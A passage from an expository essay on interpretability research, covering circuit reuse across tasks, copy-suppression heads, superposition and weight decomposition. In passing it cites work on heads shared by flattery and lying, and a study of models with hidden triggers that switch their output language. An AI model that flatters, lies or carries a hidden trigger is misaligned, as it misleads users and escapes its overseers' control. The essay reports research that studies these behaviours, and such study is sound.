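| capital | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Without the first step, "Paris" would tie with "Berlin" at 2. Without the second, it would tie with "euro" at 3. So the first step excludes the capitals of other countries, and the second excludes facts about France that have nothing to do with its capital. The description "raises the scores of associated words" is true of both steps, but it explains what each contributed only when we add what the operation received. The roles of the two steps explain why the answer was "Paris", but we can't use them to predict what the same operation would do with "Japan" and "currency". We can predict that from the general description if we know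 which words the network associates with each.

The compromise works only if the component has a constant operation that we can describe briefly. A trained network comes closer to meeting this condition than a brain does, because its weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. Each component therefore computes the same exact function in every context, but that function may not have a short description. For example, a head might copy any name it attends to, but raise the score of "to" whenever it attends to a verb. The best brief account of this head would be a list like Burnston's for MT, with one entry for names and another for verbs. We can't tell from a real head's contribution to "Mary" whether it is like this or like the Fourier subroutine, because either kind could make the same contribution to that sentence.

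## Whether a component does the same thing in different tasks

To find out whether a head has one constant operation or several unrelated ones, researchers must examine it in more than one task. Two tasks share a head if it matters for both. They share an operation if the head does the same thing to its inputs in both, and a role if that operation contributes to the answer in the same way. If the toy head copies the right name in one task and a wrong colour in another, the tasks share the head and its operation, but not its role. Tasks can also share a role without sharing a head, if each relies on a different copying head.

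### Two tasks in GPT-2 Medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), an early test of reuse, compared indirect object identification with a task about coloured objects. A prompt in the second task might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, then ask what colour the pencil is. A worked example with different objects comes first, to show that the answer should be a colour.

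The experiments used GPT-2 Medium, which is larger than GPT-2 small and has 384 attention heads. In all 1,000 test sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject. On the coloured objects task, it always answered with one of the three colours in the prompt, but it chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing.

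To find the heads behind each behaviour, Merullo and colleagues used path patching, a method that Wang and colleagues had introduced. If we patch a head in the ordinary way, everything after it changes too, so we can't tell whether the head affected the answer directly or through later heads. Path patching separates these effects:

1. Run the network on two prompts with different answers, and store its internal values.
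2. Run the first prompt again with one head's output taken from the second, while holding the other heads at their original values. Any change in the final scores is that head's direct effect.
3. Having found the heads with the largest direct effects, look for earlier heads that affect them, by letting only those later heads respond to the patch.
4. Continue backwards in the same way.

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium closely resembled the one in GPT-2 small. The coloured-objects circuit also began with heads that respond to a repeated word, here "pencil", and ended with mover heads that copy a word into the answer. Between them were three "content gatherer" heads, which bring information about the question to the last position. When the researchers stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, close to guessing. Doing the same to randomly chosen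 heads in the same layers left accuracy at about 50 per cent.

The repeated word therefore indicates what the mover heads should not copy in the indirect-object task, but what they should copy in the coloured-objects task. Many of the mover heads were the same, and in both tasks the more attention they gave a word, the more they raised its score. For these heads, the study found that the two tasks shared the part, its operation and its role.

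### What the overlap measures

Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2 per cent of heads at each stage and reported that the circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78 per cent. The 32 are all the heads that belong to at least one of the circuits. Four of them belong only to the indirect-object circuit and three only to the coloured-objects circuit. This way of measuring overlap is called the Jaccard index:

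J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 25 / (25 + 4 + 3) ≈ 0.78

The circuits contain 29 and 28 heads. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from 384 heads, would share 29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1 heads on average. This baseline is rather easy to beat because important heads tend to occur in certain layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which looks for heads common to flattery and lying, therefore adds a second baseline that accounts for layers. But even if both of Merullo and colleagues' circuits came from the same half of the layers, random sets drawn from that half would share only about four heads.

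Any two tasks might need some of the same basic machinery, so a comparison with other tasks is more informative. Merullo and colleagues also traced circuits for choosing a year later than a given one and for naming a country's capital. They reported the overlaps with these circuits as fractions of the new circuit, which makes them hard to compare with the 78 per cent. The table gives them as Jaccard indices, recalculated using only attention heads.

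| Tasks compared | Heads in each circuit | Heads shared | Jaccard index | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, coloured objects | 29, 28 | 25 | 78% | 2.1 |
| Indirect object, later year | 29, 9 | 3 | 9% | 0.7 |
| Coloured objects, later year | 28, 9 | 4 | 12% | 0.7 |
| Indirect object, capitals | 29, 7 | 4 | 13% | 0.5 |
| Coloured objects, capitals | 28, 7 | 4 | 13% | 0.5 |

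Clearly, not every pair of tasks overlaps as much as the first two. But the index is also low whenever one circuit is much smaller than the other. A circuit of seven heads can't score more than 7/29, or 24 per cent, against a circuit of 29. Four of the seven heads in the capitals circuit are mover heads from the other tasks, so by that count most of its heads are reused.

Merullo and colleagues also chose the coloured-objects task because its solution seemed to resemble the indirect-object circuit. The 78 per cent overlap therefore shows that two tasks can share most of their heads, but it doesn't estimate how much two arbitrary tasks share. Overlap figures also don't show what the shared heads do.

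### Heads that stay active without helping

Three of the heads that belong only to the indirect-object circuit are inhibition heads, which turn the mover heads' attention away from the repeated name. They were still active on the coloured-objects task, where they attended to the three colours and to the answer in the worked example, but they treated right and wrong colours alike. Replacing their output with what they produced on another prompt increased the right colour's lead by 1 to 3 per cent, so they were slightly hurting the model's performance.

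Inhibiting every option equally is useless, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a mover head attends only to the three colours and their raw scores are equal, so the softmax gives each a third of the attention. If an inhibition head lowers all three scores by 1, each colour still gets a third. If it lowers only the scores of the two wrong colours, by 1.5 each, the right colour gets 1 / (1 + 2e^−1.5), or about 69 per cent.

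Merullo and colleagues tried something similar in the real model. They forced the three inhibition heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours, and did the same with a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and every answer that had been right stayed right. Accuracy was 81.5 per cent when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1 per cent when they changed only the negative mover. After the change to the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as we would expect from the indirect-object circuit.

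The final accuracy doesn't measure what the model can do by itself, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover's share of the improvement is also unsurprising, since a head that lowers whatever it attends to will obviously help if someone points it at the wrong answers. The inhibition heads provide better evidence, because most of their effect had to pass through the mover heads. (One of them also lowers scores directly, but not by enough to explain the improvement.)

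The inhibition heads kept their disposition to turn attention away from what they attend to, but they played no role in suppressing wrong answers in the coloured-objects task until the researchers supplied the right stimulus. The experiment also helps us choose between general descriptions of the heads. "Turns attention away from whatever it attends to" fits both tasks, whereas "suppresses repeated words" fits only the indirect-object task, because in the coloured-objects task the heads attended to colours that were not repeated.

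Attention heads that are both labelled negative movers can have different roles. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that behave like name movers with the sign reversed. These heads attended to both the right name and the wrong one, and reduced the right name's lead. Wang and colleagues speculated that they hedge the model's predictions, which would lower its loss when it is wrong. In GPT-2 Medium, a head with the same label had a much more useful role.

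| Model and task | What the negative mover mostly attends to | Effect on the right answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | Both names | Reduces it |
| GPT-2 Medium, indirect object | The repeated name | Increases it, more than any other head does |
| GPT-2 Medium, coloured objects | The first token of the prompt | Almost none |

The heads in the first two rows belong to different networks, so no single component changed its role between them. But the claim that negative movers make the right answer less likely, which holds in GPT-2 small, is false in GPT-2 Medium. The description of their operation, "lowers the score of whatever it attends to", is true in all three cases.

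### Induction heads and learning from examples

"Induction head" is probably the best-known general description of a component. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a test on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token last time, and raises that token's score. Since the tokens are random, the test doesn't depend on any task, so it identifies a disposition.

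Olsson and colleagues also proposed, more broadly, that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to improve its predictions using earlier parts of the text. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. During training, the ability improved suddenly, just as induction heads formed. When a change to the architecture altered whether or when the heads could form, the improvement shifted to match. Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues considered their evidence strong for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large models.

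Wang and colleagues soon found induction heads with a different role. In the indirect-object circuit, these heads respond to the second "John" by attending to the word after the first "John". Induction heads usually do this, but the circuit uses the result to signal that "John" has occurred before, not to predict the next word. Wang and colleagues concluded that a component's main function "does not always give a full picture".

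Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the broader claim in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose outputs carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To find the function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled example answers and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

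Yin and Steinhardt selected the top 2 per cent of heads of each kind, induction heads and function vector heads. In seven of the models no head was in both groups, but the two properties were correlated, and function vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90 per cent of heads. Ablating induction heads could therefore do damage by removing heads that also carry function vectors. To avoid this, they ablated induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and then did the reverse.

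In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads harmed learning from examples about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function vector heads still harmed it considerably. But on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between late and early tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the gap shrank as models grew. Researchers had been using "in-context learning" for two abilities that depend on different heads.

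Yin and Steinhardt's selection method slightly favours function vector heads in this comparison. They chose function vector heads by how much the heads contribute to correct answers, and induction heads by where the heads attend, without testing whether those heads copy. It is therefore less surprising that ablating function vector heads does more damage. But they measured the damage on tasks they had not used to choose the heads, so the result does show that the same heads help with many tasks.

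Some function vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training. This doesn't show that one component can perform different operations in different tasks, because training changes the weights and can therefore give a head a new disposition. Within a trained model, the description of heads as performing induction was accurate. The tests undermined the inference that heads play a leading role in learning from examples because they perform induction.

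### The same task with a different prompt

We can also keep the task the same and change the prompt, as Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) did with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit identifies the names, removes any that occurs more than once, and outputs the one that remains. Nainani and colleagues inserted "Mary was happy" before the part where John gives the drink. Both names then occurred twice, so the algorithm left no name to output. In another version, they added another sentence about Mary, so that her name occurred three times.

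The model still gave "Mary" the higher score, though by a smaller margin. The original circuit, run without the rest of the model, did better than the whole model. The figures are averages of the right name's score minus the wrong name's.

| Prompt | Whole model | Original circuit alone | Circuit found for this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Both twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
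| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit's success was an artefact of the ablation. To run a circuit alone, researchers mean-ablate every connection outside it. The original circuit included connections that carry the signal that "John" has occurred twice, but none that carry the same signal about "Mary", because the correct name was never repeated in the original sentences. The ablation therefore removed the competing signal about "Mary", which is present in the whole model, and the circuit suppressed "John" every time.

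When Nainani and colleagues searched for a new circuit for each kind of prompt, they found the same 26 heads both times, and only the connections differed. The original circuit has 110 connections. Both new circuits keep all of these, but one adds 10 and the other adds 20, which gives overlaps of 92 and 85 per cent.

The heads also performed the same operations as before. The heads that detect repetition responded to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and the mover heads still copied. But the signal about "Mary" now turned attention away from the right answer, so detecting repetition, which had been entirely helpful, was now partly harmful. Wang and colleagues' descriptions of individual heads were still largely accurate on these prompts, but their account of the circuit as a three-step algorithm failed.

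The new circuits reproduce only about 77 per cent of the model's preference. They also don't fully explain how the model chooses between two repeated names, although the order of the names matters and one early head attends mostly to whichever name comes first.

Later studies found that the wording of a prompt affects how a model does a task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate indirect-object circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into groups by prompt format. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared two styles of prompting for the same tasks. On average, 73 per cent of one class of heads served both styles, and these heads produced the same outputs in both. Heads shared by different tasks often produced different outputs for each task. However, a copying head would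 also produce different outputs if it received different words, so different outputs alone don't show that a head performs a different operation in each task.

### Whether the early findings hold in larger models

The high overlap between particular heads does not hold in general. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on each of their two main tasks in two larger versions of GPT-2. The tasks shared five of the ten heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But when they checked what GPT-2 XL's top indirect-object heads did on the coloured-objects task, four were still mover heads and one was still a negative mover, even though they were no longer among the most important heads. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger network has more paths to the same result, so two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same heads.

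Overlap can also increase with model size. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models with hidden triggers that make them switch to French or German. The two triggers shared three, five and six of their top ten heads in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters (Jaccard indices of 0.18, 0.33 and 0.43). Switching to French and switching to German are much more alike than naming a person and naming a colour, so these results needn't conflict with those from GPT-2.

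In newer models too, different components can play the same role in different tasks. *Weight Patching* (2026) studied six kinds of instruction-following in Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. Very few of the most important heads or neurons served most of the tasks, but the models followed the same general sequence of stages in each. "Llama has a component that carries out this stage" could therefore be true for every task, even if a different component carries it out in each.

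*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to using overlap as evidence. Li and Subramani compared six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, treating attention heads and whole feed-forward networks as components. With one common method of finding circuits, the circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Circuits overlapped heavily even for tasks as different as addition and answering exam questions. The circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped less, with an index of only 0.23.

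Li and Subramani then ablated the circuits. With the first method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. A component may therefore belong to two circuits just because the model needs it for almost everything. Li and Subramani point out that earlier studies, including one by Merullo and colleagues, took shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without ruling out this possibility.

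This criticism applies less to the 78 per cent overlap in GPT-2 Medium than to high overlaps in general, because Merullo and colleagues counted only heads in that comparison and found little overlap with the later-year task. Much of the overlap in the newer models comes from feed-forward networks. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward networks. Still, a high overlap in a newer model means little until someone compares it with the overlap between unrelated tasks.

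Using smaller components doesn't solve the problem. When Li and Subramani used individual neurons, circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, and ablating a task's own circuit harmed performance on that task far more than ablating another task's circuit. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89 per cent for whole components. So the neurons that distinguish one task from another mostly vary between examples of the same task.

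Two tasks may also share only their final step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that a symbolic task and one in ordinary language used some of the same heads, but both tasks required a yes or no answer, so the shared heads might only have helped to produce it. The paper advises against assuming that heads will or won't be reused in a new setting. The indirect-object and coloured-objects tasks both end with copying a word, but they also share the earlier heads that detect repetition.

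### The same facts under different instructions

When two tasks use different texts, a head may behave differently only because it has different words to work on. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the facts fixed. Each prompt stated whether there were connections from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. One instruction asked whether the path from A through B to C existed, and the other asked about the direct connection from A to C.

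One study measured how later parts of the network responded to small changes in the output of selected heads. In five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, these responses depended on the instruction. In the smallest model, one head's influence on a later head more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, when the question changed from one about the path to one about the direct connection.

In a second experiment, the facts in the prompt were numbered, and the question was about the first. Mohapatra and Bassett averaged the difference between a model's internal values when it was asked about the second fact and when it was asked about the first, and added the result at an early layer. The written question was still about the first fact, but Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answered as if it were about the second in all 512 prompts where the answers differed. Two later heads also switched to responding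 mainly to the second fact, whose share of their total response rose by 69 to 97 percentage points.

The two heads may appear to change what they do only because their inputs change, as when an earlier head redirects the toy head's attention. Perhaps they pass on whichever fact the earlier layers select. Mohapatra and Bassett did not test this, so their result is compatible with either a constant operation or one that varies with the task.

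Another of their experiments is harder to explain by the head's input. They asked versions of the two models with extra training on such tasks whether two particular connections were both present. If one is absent, the other makes no difference to the answer. They added the same change to a head's output in cases where the other connection was present and cases where it was absent. The average squared response of a later head was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, when the connection being tested could affect the answer. Because the added change was the same, the difference must have come from the rest of the network, and a complete description of how the first head operates would not have predicted it.

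How much such differences matter seems to vary between models. Restoring either of the two heads from the second experiment to its original output reversed less than 2 per cent of the effect on the answer, so each head contributed little to the switch. Mohapatra and Bassett also tried to predict how the later head would respond to changes in the earlier one, using either a rule fitted to the model's current task or the average rule for both tasks. The task-specific rule reduced the error by 53.6 per cent in Gemma but by only 5.0 per cent in Qwen, where the average rule did almost as well.

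## Whether one description can cover a component with several jobs

A single rule describes a component well across tasks only if the component does much the same thing in all of them, and many components don't seem to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that might respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Saying that this neuron responds to cities, dates, code or names would be general and true, but it might only list separate facts without stating a tendency that could explain them.

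### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

The usual explanation for a component having several jobs is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the mention of a city. If there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours and two dimensions. We can do the same with three kinds of text and two neurons. Suppose a network represents each kind by a pair of neuron values:

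city = (1, 0), date = (−0.5, 0.87), code = (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text contains two of them, their pairs of numbers are added together. To check for a date, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the corresponding number in the pair for "date", adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

| The text contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | City reading | Date reading | Code reading |
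|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A date | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A city and a date | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are right when the text contains only one of the three features, too weak when it contains two, and zero when it contains all three. This matters little if the features are rare. If each occurs independently in 1 per cent of texts, two or more occur together in only about 3 texts in 10,000. But if each occurs in half of all texts, two or more occur together half the time, and the scheme is useless. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small trained networks, including one that had to represent five features in two dimensions, store additional features in superposition when the features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

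Both neurons in the example are polysemantic. Neuron 1 has the value −0.5 for both dates and code, so its value alone can't show which of them the text contains. Its responses also depend on an arbitrary choice. If we rotated all three pairs and the later layer's numbers by 90 degrees, every reading would stay the same, but neuron 1 would now have the value 0 for cities and opposite values for dates and code.

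However, superposition may not be the whole explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and notes that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

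### When a list names one property

Philosophers call a disposition multi-track if it has several kinds of manifestation. Gilbert Ryle's example was hardness. A hard object resists being deformed, makes a sharp sound when struck, and hurts anyone who bumps into it. Hardness is more than a list of these effects, because the same rigid structure accounts for all of them. If we softened the object, they would all change together. We can also predict effects we haven't tested, such as that the object will dent a softer one.

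By contrast, we could invent a word for things that are both fragile and magnetic. It would cover breaking when struck and attracting iron, but knowing that something does one would give us no reason to expect the other or anything further.

We can ask the same two questions of a polysemantic component: whether its several jobs have a common basis, and whether they follow a rule that extends to new cases. The second question is more useful, because using the same neuron is too weak a test of a common basis. Setting neuron 1 to zero would disturb the readings of cities, dates and code together, because all three depend on its value. But they aren't tracks of one disposition, since no rule connects them and the rotated network works without this shared dependence.

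Some lists pass this test. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that respond both to the "bank" of a river and to a "bank" that lends money. It reports that most of them are insensitive to the difference and encode the form of the word, though they appear to have two unrelated jobs. For these neurons, "responds to riverbanks or to financial institutions" is a clumsy way of saying "responds to the word 'bank'", which describes a single tendency and also predicts a response to a bank of clouds.

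### One head over all kinds of text

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) made a more ambitious attempt in *Copy Suppression*. They studied one of Wang and colleagues' two negative movers in GPT-2 small, the heads that lower the right name's score. Olsson and colleagues had described heads that do the opposite of induction. When a sequence repeats, these heads lower the score of the token that came next the first time. *Copy Suppression* argued that one general description covers both behaviours, and tested it on OpenWebText, an open recreation of the model's training data.

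They called the general behaviour copy suppression. It has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head lowers the token's score, which makes other continuations, such as "war", more probable.

McDougall and colleagues first looked at the 5 per cent of predictions on which the head had the greatest effect. These predictions accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model. The team checked a sample of them for all three steps and found copy suppression in 80 per cent of the sample.

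They then examined the head's weights. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, if the head attended fully to the token, the token's score would be among the ten it lowers most. The weights that direct the head's attention also fitted the description. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, when the model is predicting a token, the head's strongest match is that same token. These calculations use artificial inputs. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token's score was among the ten it lowered most in 78 per cent of cases.

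Finally, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, to see how much of its effect remained. At each position they kept its output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of these they kept only the part that lowered that token's own score. They compared the result with removing the head's direct effect entirely:

effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

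Each D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after the ablation. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For example, if removing the head changed the predictions by 0.010, and keeping only copy suppression changed them by 0.0023, the description would explain 77 per cent of the head's effect. The actual figure was 76.9 per cent, and it was 88.1 per cent for the predictions that depended most on the head.

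The missing 23 per cent needn't consist of other jobs. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post about the work, reports that the head also suppresses close variants of the token it attends to, such as a plural or a capitalised form. The ablation keeps only the effect on the exact token, so it may discard some copy suppression. But the rule for choosing tokens is permissive. It keeps ten tokens in a text of 200, and applying this rule alone, with no restriction on what the head writes, preserved 95.2 per cent of the effect.

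In the indirect-object task, the head is doing copy suppression, and is not specialised for names or for opposing right answers. By the time it acts, the name movers have made "Mary" a strong prediction, and "Mary" has already occurred, so the head lowers the name's score as it would lower the score of "love". The same rule covers repeated sequences of random tokens, where induction heads supply the prediction. Of all the heads in GPT-2 small, this one scored highest both for suppressing the right name and for suppressing the continuation of a repeated sequence.

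The rule also explains part of the compensation by later heads when researchers ablate the name movers, which had looked like a further job. Suppose a copy-suppression head normally subtracts 2 from the lead of "Mary" but subtracts only 0.8 after the ablation, because there is less copying to suppress. The head has then restored 1.2 of the lead. McDougall and colleagues found that this head and a similar one accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation. Copy suppression thus resembles hardness, because its several manifestations follow from one rule.

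A later replication study, *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, found something similar in heads that favour a true answer when the prompt contains a false one. These heads seem to suppress copied words in general instead of identifying false statements.

The researchers know what the head writes (the manifestation of its disposition) much better than what makes it attend (the stimulus). When they let only the directions that represent predicted tokens control its attention, the description performed much worse, so the head must also respond to something else. They also found no other head that fitted so cleanly, including in larger models. One success shows that a head with several task labels can have a single general description, but not how often this happens.

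### Giving the disposition to a smaller unit

If nobody can find a rule that unites a component's jobs, the component may be the wrong thing to describe. In the example with two neurons, "responds to dates" is false of both neurons but true of the direction (−0.5, 0.87). *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that neurons can be polysemantic because the directions learned in training need not align with the neurons, which are fixed by the architecture.

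Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to find such directions. These are extra networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. According to *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), two teams showed in 2023 that the method turns polysemantic neurons into features that mostly respond to one thing each. This alone doesn't confirm the superposition hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that the method can find interpretable features even without superposition.

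Feature splitting is a bigger problem for general descriptions. When researchers allow a longer list of features, a broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. For example, a feature for people's names might split into separate features for names in stories, news reports and author lists. Bushnaq and colleagues observe that, in the extreme, this would produce the lookup table described earlier.

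Splitting spreads one job across several features, the reverse of the problem with a polysemantic neuron, which has too many jobs for one description. Each narrow feature may have a clear description, but if the network treats names alike in stories and in news reports, no single feature explains that shared treatment. We also can't choose how many features to list just to get the description we hoped for, unless we agree with the pluralists that different divisions of a network suit different purposes.

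### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by splitting the network's weights instead of its activations. A component's weights are the causal basis of what it tends to do, so this is a natural approach for anyone interested in dispositions, although Bushnaq and colleagues don't present it that way.

They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c · v_cᵀ

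Here v_c is the direction that piece c reads from its input, and u_c is the direction it writes to its output. The more of v_c the input contains, the more of u_c the piece adds. A piece is about as close as a network can come to a disposition with one stimulus and one manifestation.

There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. Take a matrix that copies two names with a strength of 5. We could split it into one piece that reads and writes "Mary" and another that reads and writes "John". We could also split it into one piece that reads and writes the sum of the two names and another that reads and writes their difference. When the input is "Mary", the sum piece adds 2.5 to both names, and the difference piece adds 2.5 to "Mary" and −2.5 to "John". The total is still 5 for "Mary" and 0 for "John", but it takes both pieces to produce it, whereas the first split needs only one.

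The method favours splits in which the model needs few pieces for each input. A second network learns to estimate how much of each piece must remain, at each position in a text, to keep the model's output unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues call this estimate the piece's causal importance. They require that the unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, and they use an adversarial procedure to search for the most damaging combination.

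This requirement discourages splitting. Suppose the decomposition contained three copies of the "Mary" piece, one for shops, one for meetings and one for letters, and rated only the first as important in a sentence about a shop. It should then be possible to remove the other two or leave them in without changing the output. But leaving them in would make the output 15 instead of 5, so the decomposition would fail.

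The researchers allowed 38,912 pieces for their small language model. The model used about 10,000 of them, and an average of 205 mattered at any one position. To test for splitting, the researchers repeated the procedure with half, twice and four times as many pieces available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by the count they adopted for this test. Transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, imitate a layer's computation. In two kinds of transcoder, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

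The pieces were also fairly easy to interpret. When a language model was shown several texts that activated a piece and one that did not, it picked out the odd one about as often as it did for transcoder features, provided the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1.

But the decomposition is far from perfect. Running the model with only the pieces rated above 0.5 raised its prediction error from 2.71 to 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8 per cent of its training. The adversary could also still change the model's predictions greatly, by 0.83 on the measure used for copy suppression after 20 steps of searching and by 40.2 after 320 steps. Some pieces rated unimportant must therefore matter a lot in certain combinations.

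Even single pieces sometimes had two jobs. A piece that reads a direction v responds positively to inputs that point along v and negatively to inputs that point the opposite way. If cities lie in one direction and dates in the other, the piece writes u for cities and −u for dates, which could serve two unrelated purposes. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions and added a penalty for pieces that matter too often, which makes the method more likely to split them. They aren't confident that this is the best penalty and say the field lacks a general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. Whether the method produces one piece with two jobs or two pieces with one job each therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of penalty.

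### What activates a component and what it affects

So far we have mostly described neurons and features by what activates them. A disposition also has a manifestation, which we can't infer from the stimulus alone. A neuron described as "a neuron for Texas" might respond to mentions of Texas, make the model more likely to write "Texas", or do both.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, borrow a distinction from neuroscience. A unit's receptive field is what it responds to, and its projective field is what it affects. Its contribution to an output combines the two. In the simplest version,

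contribution = activation × (change in the output per unit of activation)

If a unit has an activation of 4, and each increase of 1 in its activation lowers the "panda" score by 0.5, the unit contributes −2 to that score. Someone who looked only at activations might call it a panda detector because it responds strongly to pictures of pandas, even though it lowers the "panda" score.

Melander and colleagues measured contributions in ResNet-50, an image classification network, using a more accurate method that averages over several steps. Across 50,000 images, contributions were concentrated in fewer units than activations were, so many active units contributed little to the answer. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of units that tended to contribute together. These groups matched particular image classes more closely than groups based on activations did, especially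 in the middle layers. Describing what activates a unit therefore leaves out much of what we need to explain the network's answer.

In Bushnaq and colleagues' language model, too, what activates a piece can be a poor guide to when it affects the output. One piece responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it mostly affects the output when a word like "there" or "it" comes before the verb, as in "there is", and not in phrases like "she is". This is because the piece belongs to the query weights, and a query directs attention only if an earlier position supplies a matching key.

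Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe both sides automatically. For each neuron that matters on a prompt, they record how much each word of the input contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next word. They often found neurons with similar inputs and opposite effects. To avoid grouping these together, they compare two neurons by

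similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

where a is the similarity of their inputs and c is the similarity of their effects, with negative values counted as zero. Two neurons with a = 0.9 and c = 0.3 score 0.45. If their effects are opposed, they score 0, however similar their inputs are.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" With 16 groups, 0.1 per cent of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4 per cent for a standard method that joined the two records. A language model then wrote separate descriptions of each group's inputs and effects. The researchers scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict the recorded values, with 1 as a perfect score. The automatic descriptions did about as well as human ones for inputs (0.77 and 0.78) and better for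 effects (0.81 and 0.65). The human labels included "Texas", which suggests an input, and "say Austin", which suggests an effect. This may be why one short label didn't always cover both.

Recording both sides still doesn't establish a component's causal role. The calculation relies on local rates of change, so it shares some weaknesses of the influence graphs discussed earlier. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traced contributions in GPT-2 small and found that parts of the earliest layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not it posed the indirect-object task. On similar prompts without the task, known parts of the circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the traced contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often. The earliest layer hardly changed, so its large contribution wasn't specific to the task.

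### Whether finer units remove the difficulty

Smaller units solve the problem in some cases. It was a mistake to look for one description of each of the two neurons that represented cities, dates and code, and describing the three directions instead removes the need for a list. Smaller units also helped with attention heads in Bushnaq and colleagues' model. One head attended mainly to the previous token, so researchers would usually call it a "previous token head". But only about 60 per cent of its attention went there, and several other heads in the layer did some of the same work. The decomposition found a query piece and a key piece that spread this behaviour over several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. "Attends to recent tokens" therefore describes the pair of pieces better than it describes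 any single head.

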